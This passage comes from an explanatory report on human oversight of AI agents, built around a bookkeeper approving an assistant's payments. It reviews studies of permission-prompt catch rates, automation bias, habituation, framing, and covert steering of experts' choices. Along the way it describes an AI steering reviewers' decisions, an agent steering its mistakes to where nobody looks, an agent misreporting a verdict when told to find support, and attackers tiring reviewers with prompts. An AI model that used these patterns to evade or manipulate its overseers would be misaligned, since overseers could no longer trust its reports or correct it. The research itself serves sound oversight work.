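The threshold is about 2 when 1% of payments are harmful and about 20 when 0.1% are. As the assistant improves, even an ideal reviewer would approve more payments that look slightly odd and catch a smaller share of the harmful ones, so a falling catch rate doesn't always mean she is paying less attention.

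### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured a catch rate directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

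The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reviews each action in the user's place. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and did equally well early and late in a session. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

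If those rates applied to the firm's payments, which nobody has shown, the bookkeeper would reduce the $48,000 loss to about $41,500 and the classifier would reduce it to about $5,300.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval didn't hurt them, and someone whose own database was at risk might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and dangerous commands in real use can be subtle. Anthropic didn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected, so we can't tell whether they failed to notice the danger or were reluctant to refuse.

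Outside evidence on the classifier is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope ambiguous. Anthropic had earlier estimated that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use. The miss rate on these tasks was much higher, partly because auto mode didn't check some file edits. Willison accepts that constant approval requests won't produce safe behaviour but points to the 11% of commands that auto mode allowed. He also wants independent confirmation that auto mode stops hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

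### The comparison from real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Those percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from customers who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. If the system flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto mode sessions, the overall rate of serious harm would be 0.063% with manual approval and 0.072% in auto mode, which would reverse the ranking. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, so the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall.

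Users also chose their own mode. People who keep manual approval may do so because they work on live systems, where a mistake does more damage.

Both of Anthropic's comparisons are between one check and another. Neither includes sessions with no check, although a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. A person who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands still prevents some harm, and Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

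### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the approval rate alone isn't enough evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

Medicine has a similar problem with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates ranging from 46% to 96%. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides to be appropriate. People may click through most warnings because they aren't reading them or because most aren't worth heeding.

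The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything out of habit. They see each plan once, in ordinary language, when it is still easy to change course, while a permission prompt may be the fortieth they have seen that afternoon and show a line of code.

A user might reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. The contrast suggests that people engage more with choices they understand and have opinions about, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a plan.

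### A higher catch rate among people without software backgrounds

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the experiment with a simulated day of 18 agent actions. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. They also allowed 94.1% of the required actions, so they were refusing selectively.

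The conditions favoured the reviewer because there were only 18 prompts, each described the action's effect in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Most participants refused to let the agent read private messages or buy a $25 lounge pass, but 30 of the 34 let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Such a call is also a milder problem than a command that destroys data, so the two catch rates don't measure quite the same ability.

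Even under these conditions, about 40% of the unauthorised actions went ahead, and participants still reported a high sense of control.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. They tracked a target, watched a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Those students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. Skitka published the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

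On six occasions, the aid failed to announce an event. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, and all but one student followed at least one.

The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors well. Students who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the task.

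Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid improved responses to the many events it got right but worsened responses to the few it got wrong, which are the errors a confirmation step is meant to catch.

A confirmation step can stop a harmful action that the assistant proposes, but it can't correct the assistant's failure to propose a necessary one. For example, a bookkeeper can refuse a proposed payment to a fraudster, but she sees no prompt if the assistant overlooks an urgent invoice.

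Skitka tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second person didn't reduce errors, so a second signature on every payment may protect the firm less than its owner expects. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation didn't reduce errors either. Teaching students about these particular errors reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

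Professionals show the same bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7% when it was right. The figures were 24.8% and 81.3% for those with moderate experience, and 45.5% and 82.3% for the most experienced. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study doesn't measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

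### Habituation

People respond less to a stimulus the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied this over three weeks with 102 students who installed phone apps from an experimental app store. Before each installation, the store showed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and knew they could lose course credit for accepting too many of them.

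Students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation doesn't require many prompts. The refusal rate partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

A study of doctors and nurse practitioners complicates this explanation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million reminders about recommended care. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders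 didn't decline over the following months. The number of reminders and the share that were repeats seemed to matter more than how long clinicians had been receiving them.

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation, but testers may also have grown tired, or concluded from fifty harmless prompts that the next one would be harmless too. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve only because they want to keep working.

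An attacker could exploit any of these causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a fraudster might submit thirty small, genuine-looking invoices before a large false one.

### Missing information

Even an attentive reviewer will sometimes fail, because the confirmation prompt doesn't contain the information she needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats noticing the relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring. If a payment form shows the supplier's name but not last month's account number, the bookkeeper can't tell from the form that the number has changed.

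*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, of which 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 reports, users had allowed all actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. People rarely report prompts that worked, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these numbers.

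*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nothing on the screen signals a problem. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. In some tasks, the fault made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed it out. In others, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

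Participants readily noticed the faults that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore can't rely on the bookkeeper to say when she is unsure. Catch rates also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a single rate for a person doesn't show how likely they are to catch a fault in a given task.

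Watching an agent can also narrow what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or preselected extras. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. This was mostly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, which left some tasks unfinished. But they noticed fewer of the tricks when supervising, because they followed the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

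### Lost skills and the design of agents

Bainbridge (1983) described what is now known as the irony of automation. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators need manual skill to take over and knowledge to diagnose the fault, but skills deteriorate without use. Automation therefore leaves operators with the hardest cases and removes the practice that would prepare them.

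A bookkeeper who has paid suppliers by hand for ten years knows which ones would be unlikely to change banks. After three years of clicking to approve an agent's payments, she may no longer know this, and her successor may never have learned it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse by design. Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent and following a plan that unfolds faster than they can read. Developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and output, and treat users' ability to supervise them as a separate matter.

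Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves quickly when an explanation sounds fluent. If the developer counts her approval as a success and trains the next version on it, the system learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens her checking further. An agent that learned which failures people overlook could even steer its mistakes to where nobody looks. Much of the paper's evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early studies of AI-assisted writing. Nobody seems to have followed the same reviewers of AI agents for years and measured how many errors they catch.

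One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes attention that users already lack.

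Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want software to handle routine checks so that people can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. The two differ on how to manage those people. Mitchell and colleagues want firms to maintain staff's skills by having them regularly do the task without AI, and to rotate them between tasks before they tire.

### Conditions under which confirmation helps

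Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to reduce the risk. The studies of prompts and alerts suggest that, in practice, this requires giving reviewers only a few decisions that matter and make sense to them, enough time to examine each one, and a real possibility of saying no.

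Companies already try to limit how many decisions people have to make. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

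Such a filter reduces losses only if the bookkeeper's catch rate rises enough to make up for the harmful payments she no longer sees. Suppose software approves 900 of the firm's 1,000 payments and refers 100 to her, including nine of the ten harmful ones. She never reviews the tenth, so her catch rate on the other nine has to rise by a ninth, for example from 54% to 60%, just to keep losses from misses the same. If it rises from 14% to 60%, those losses fall from $41,280 to about $22,000. She also has good reason to be more suspicious, because nearly one in ten of the payments she sees is harmful, up from one in a hundred.

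Whether attention improves that much is uncertain. The drop during long coding sessions and the clinicians' response to additional reminders suggest it might. In the simulated-day experiment, however, people who saw only the ten actions a model had referred to them blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised ones, a slightly smaller share than people who saw all 18 blocked. People who wrote their own standing rules saw about 11 prompts and approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions that reached them. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Some participants may also have assumed the actions they saw had already been checked.

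The evidence that people consider consequential choices more carefully is mostly indirect. It includes the 39% rejection rate for plans and interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues in which people said they checked AI output more closely when the task was important. The prompt has to make the stakes visible, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. For the bookkeeper, "first payment to this account; the bank cannot recall it after 4 p.m." would be more useful than a reference number.

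Whether reviewers can understand a choice depends on what they know as well as on how it is worded. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the groups at either end had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A firm would do better to have payments approved by someone who knows its suppliers than by someone who knows the software.

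Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so five more minutes might not have revealed the other faults. But careful checking clearly takes longer than a click. In the simulated day, people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, too little time to call a supplier.

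Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A bookkeeper has a pseudo-option if the owner pays every invoice she rejects. Her power is also limited if the firm judges her by how many invoices she clears in a day. Few experiments have varied how much power the supervisor has, but the participants who supervised an agent on manipulative websites protected themselves mainly by stopping it.

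A middle option between approving and rejecting reduces the cost of a false alarm. If the bookkeeper can hold a doubtful payment for an hour and ask the owner, a false alarm might cost $2 instead of a lost $96 discount. With 1% of payments harmful, the best threshold for acting on a suspicion then falls from about 2 to 0.04, so she should hold almost any payment that bothers her, even when it is probably fine.

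The firm can also measure its own catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors among an agent's proposals, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. If the owner planted twenty false payments over a year, blocking the bank connection for each, and the bookkeeper caught twelve, her estimated catch rate would be 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, but the estimate would still be a better basis for setting payment limits than assuming she catches everything.

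## How a recommendation shapes the decision of the person who receives it

The bookkeeper's catch rate measures how often she stops a harmful payment, but most of the assistant's recommendations aren't harmful. If two suppliers want payment this week and the account can cover only one, either choice may be defensible, and a reviewer who looks for errors will find nothing to reject. The way the assistant presents the choice can still determine which supplier waits.

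### Steering a choice with true statements

Framing is how someone presents a choice: which options they include, in what order, with what default and what reasons. Both versions in each row of this table could be accurate for the same invoice.

| What can vary | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | Pay now or on the due date | Pay now, on the due date or in two instalments |
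| Order and default | "Pay now" comes first, with its box already ticked | "Pay now" comes last, with an empty box |
| Description of the outcome | Paying now saves $96 | Waiting costs $96 |
| Reasons given | The supplier offers a discount | Wages are due on Friday |
| Omissions | The summary leaves out that this supplier accepts late payment | The summary mentions it |

An assistant can't entirely avoid this kind of influence, because every list has an order and every summary leaves something out. Evidence that a recommendation influenced someone therefore doesn't show that anybody meant to manipulate them.

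Defaults can have large effects. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. 42% agreed to donate when they were non-donors by default, 82% stayed donors when they were donors by default, and 79% chose to donate when there was no default. The order of search results also matters. In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more by putting pages that favoured one candidate at the top.

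Advice can also make people overlook an option that is still open to them. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to that advice almost never declined, whether they asked for it or it appeared on the screen automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident.

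The advice in the study was always wrong, so the fall in accuracy isn't typical of AI advice. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more relevant to the bookkeeper, who can similarly hold a payment until she knows more. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made participants follow the AI less and decline to answer more often, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

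The neuroscience writer Tim Requarth points out in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026) that a person can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions than they would have on their own. If the assistant's summary is all about discounts, the bookkeeper may turn down each proposed early payment and never ask whether the firm should be buying from that supplier. Requarth cites an experiment in which people wrote essays on contested issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions shifted towards the suggestions, most of them didn't notice, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards removed the effect.

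### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration of framing, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

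| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose certain | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The two certain programmes have the same result, and so do the two risky ones. All four save 200 people on average. Yet support for the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed from lives saved to deaths.

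Tversky and Kahneman explained this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life adds a little less than the one before. They later estimated that the felt size of a gain or loss of `x` grows roughly as `x^0.88`. If we apply that to the disease and ignore how people weigh probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth `200^0.88`, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain programme looks better. For deaths, the certain loss of 400 feels like 195 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like 186, so the gamble looks better.

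Some researchers doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" might suggest that at least 200 will be, and possibly more. David Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200", but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson later found that it persisted in their own versions with "exactly". The effect is probably real but smaller than the 1981 study reported, since a 2014 replication across 36 samples found it to be about half as large.

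The same kind of choice can arise in accounting. Suppose the firm has paid a $6,000 deposit to a supplier that has gone bankrupt. It can settle for $2,000 now, or pursue a claim with a one-third chance of recovering everything and a two-thirds chance of recovering nothing. The assistant could write that settling recovers $2,000 or that it gives up $4,000. Both sentences are correct, so checking the figures would not reveal a fault in either. Nobody has tested whether people at small firms react as the 1981 respondents did, but if they do, most who read the first sentence would settle and most who read the second would pursue the claim.

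### A trial in which coin flips set the advice

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured an AI adviser's influence on 50 professionals who specialise in causal inference, the use of data to estimate what a programme or policy causes. They wanted to test what Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) calls the usual assumption, that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an agent.

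The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. Its board wanted to know whether to extend or discontinue an advisory service for farms. The service was worth extending if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but the board hadn't said how to measure productivity. The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation:

- whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating cost;
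- whether to compare changes before and after farms enrolled, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a virtual coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the subject and make the strongest honest case for that option. It couldn't falsify or conceal results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

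Participants followed the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share was 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for the choice of farms, according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

Some analysts would have chosen the agent's option anyway, so the researchers also estimated how far the coin flip itself changed the choices:

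`effect = P(choose option 1 | agent favours 1) − P(choose option 1 | agent favours 2)`

This came to 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), which would be the difference if 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent recommended an option before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the 38 cases where the analyst stated a preference first, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's changes to two of the choices.

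Afterwards, the analysts had to explain each choice without looking back at the conversation. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent at least once. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the others (71 versus 73 on a 100-point scale).

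The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and they were asked for reasons, so an analyst who found an argument convincing had grounds to repeat it without saying where it came from. It would therefore go too far to say that the agent deceived them or that they forgot what had happened. The researchers can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But Turner (2026) concludes from the answers, in *AI advice and expert judgment*, that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. If the firm's owner asked the bookkeeper why she had paid a certain supplier first, she might give the assistant's reasons without mentioning the assistant.

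In a study without AI that Requarth describes, experienced estate agents valued homes after seeing asking prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had judged the property itself.

### The final recommendation and the trial's limits

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. The estimated effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. This doesn't show that the agent had no effect, because with 50 people the result is compatible with anything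 from no effect to about 35 points.

There may also have been little left to decide by that stage. Each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues hadn't planned in advance, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An invoice assistant could have similar influence by choosing how to forecast the bank balance. If the forecast leaves room for only three payments, the bookkeeper still picks which three to make, but the choice of forecast has ruled out a fourth.

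Several features of the trial limit what we can conclude. The researchers publicly registered their plan only after 17 participants had started, which protects less against choosing an analysis to fit the results than registering before any data arrive. They used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and just under a third had at most two years of analysis experience. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

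The agent also had instructions to take sides, which an ordinary assistant may not have. An agent that presents both options evenly might influence people much less. But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral. When the researchers ran one alone on the same task, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

The trial contains some evidence that the agent helped. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and six of them made a serious error in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. But the eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in skill or motivation, and six out of eleven is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 23% to 83%. We therefore can't estimate from this comparison how many errors the agent prevented.

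Both options in this trial were always defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, but it did change whose assumptions the board would be relying on. Readers normally take a signature to mean that a qualified person has considered the alternatives, but here the signer had often approved a choice made by coin flip.

The researchers propose that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner suggests standing instructions for an assistant to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Asking first may help somewhat. Analysts who had already stated a view kept it in 40% of the cases where the agent disagreed, whereas analysts overall went against the agent only 14% of the time. But those who spoke first may have held stronger views, and they still gave way in most of the cases where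 the agent disagreed.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows nothing about a set of proposals, for example, will often approve whatever a well-informed subordinate suggests.

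In their model, the manager learns enough to choose for herself with probability `E`, and the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability `e`. The manager uses her own judgement when she has the information and otherwise accepts the proposal. The subordinate therefore decides with this probability:

`real authority = (1 − E) × e`

Suppose the bookkeeper has her own information about one payment in ten and the assistant makes a recommendation for 95% of them. The assistant's recommendations then determine the outcome for 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the payments, although the bookkeeper has the right to decide all of them. She could decide more of them herself by calling more suppliers, but each call takes time. Aghion and Tirole noted that overloaded managers leave more real authority to their subordinates.

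The model also explains why she might be right to follow advice. Let `B` be what a good decision is worth to the firm, and let `α` be the chance that the option the assistant favours is also good for the firm. If a bad decision or none at all is worth nothing, the expected value of a decision is:

`E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B`

If a good decision is worth $100 and `α` is 0.9, this comes to about $87, compared with $10 if she acted only on her own knowledge. If the assistant optimizes mostly for discounts and `α` is 0.2, the value is still $27. She still does better following the assistant than ignoring it, so a mediocre adviser can keep its real authority as long as she has no better source. In practice a bad payment usually costs money, which would give her a reason to stop following the assistant sooner.

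Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't fit software in every respect. It assumes that subordinates have their own interests and put in less effort if the manager keeps overruling them, which gives her a reason to hand over authority. There is no obvious reason why overruling an AI assistant would reduce its effort. The manager in the model also knows when she is relying on someone else's information, but the analysts' explanations suggest that people working with an agent may lose track of this.

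The bookkeeper has formal authority over each payment in arrangements A and B, but not in C. Her real authority could be nearly the same in all three if she gets all her information from the assistant.

### Whether written reasons improve decisions

Giving reasons with a recommendation seems likely to help people evaluate it, because a reason is easier to check than a bare verdict. Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox* (2025) by having 228 people screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

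People with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to make the choice the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Reading the AI's rationales made them follow it even more often. Those who saw only the recommendations and those who also read the rationales both made better decisions than people who worked alone, judged against experts' more thorough evaluations. But those who read the rationales did no better than those who didn't, and they may have rejected more of the promising ideas.

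In this experiment, the recommendations improved decisions, and adding reasons mainly made the recommendations more persuasive. The screeners had to work quickly, but someone with an hour for each proposal might use a rationale to find flaws in it. Reasons may also help more when a person can check them against something outside the AI's text. The bookkeeper can look up whether an account number has changed, but no record shows whether a new medical device is promising.

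Reasons also affect which adviser people want. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a November 2026 study, separates an adviser's decision from the values it uses to justify it. For example, someone who puts family first might ask whether to take a promotion. One adviser might recommend turning it down to spend time with the children. Another might recommend turning it down to stay free for a bigger job later. A third might recommend accepting because the money would support the family.

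*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and built three advisers for each of them. Across eight dilemmas, 40% of choices went to the adviser that shared the participant's reasons but recommended the opposite decision, about 31% to the one that shared both the reasons and the decision, and about 29% to the one that shared only the decision. Participants may have wanted a new perspective from someone with similar priorities. However, the study inferred each person's preferred decision from their values, so some may have privately favoured the option counted as the opposite.

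When participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched both. They also became more reluctant to use any of them as the AI's role grew, rejecting all three 12% of the time for consultation and 38% of the time for acting on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and the study didn't measure whether the advice changed anyone's decision. Still, the study suggests that people become cautious mainly when a system can act, and that many would consult an adviser whose reasons appeal to them even if its conclusion goes against their values.

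A summary can mislead even when the numbers behind it are sound. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed almost the same, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The agent mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A person who read only the conclusion would have received the opposite advice, even though the analysis was nearly the same.

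### When people resist advice

Other experiments have found very little influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinions by 21 points.

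Hidden influence was therefore much weaker than open argument, at least on this question. That doesn't contradict the trial with analysts, because the agent there also argued openly and only the coin flip was secret. The analysts had to choose within the hour, often had no view of their own, and were discussing a matter on which the agent had a preference. Voters with an established political opinion who ask a chatbot about something else are in a very different position. The bookkeeper is more like the analysts when she has to rank forty similar invoices, but if the assistant criticises a supplier she has known for ten years, her position is closer to that of the voters.

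Open persuasion by AI can change what people do with their own money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An invoice assistant isn't assigned to persuade anyone, but the result shows how effective a system can be if someone gives it that task.

People also sometimes reject advice that would help them. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, participants chose whether to tie their bonus to a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. Jennifer Logg and colleagues later found that people who hadn't seen any mistakes gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came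 from an algorithm. Trust seems to depend a good deal on whether someone has just seen the system fail.

Distrust can also hurt the firm. If the assistant correctly warns that an account number is new and the bookkeeper ignores it because last week's warning was wrong, a fraudster may get the money. The assistant can't prevent losses if its advice has no influence on her. Ideally, she would follow good advice and resist bad advice, but she often can't tell them apart, and when both options are defensible, there is no good or bad advice to distinguish.

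### One adviser for many people

A colleague with strange views about discounts affects one firm, but if a hundred firms use the same model, a bias in its recommendations could push all of their decisions in the same direction.

Suppose each of a hundred customers of one supplier decides how much to pay this month, and a typical customer pays $1,000 too much or too little. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out. If a shared adviser makes the errors similar, they add up. Let `σ²` be the variance of each decision, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and let `ρ` be the correlation between any two customers' errors. The variance of the average of `N` decisions is:

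`σ² × [1/N + ρ × (1 − 1/N)]`

The first term shrinks as more customers join, while the second approaches `ρσ²` and stays there. With `N` = 100 and `σ` = $1,000, the typical errors are:

| Correlation | Error in the average payment | Error in the supplier's total income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | $330 | $33,000 |
| 0.5 | $711 | $71,100 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred decisions is no more reliable than the average of two independent ones.

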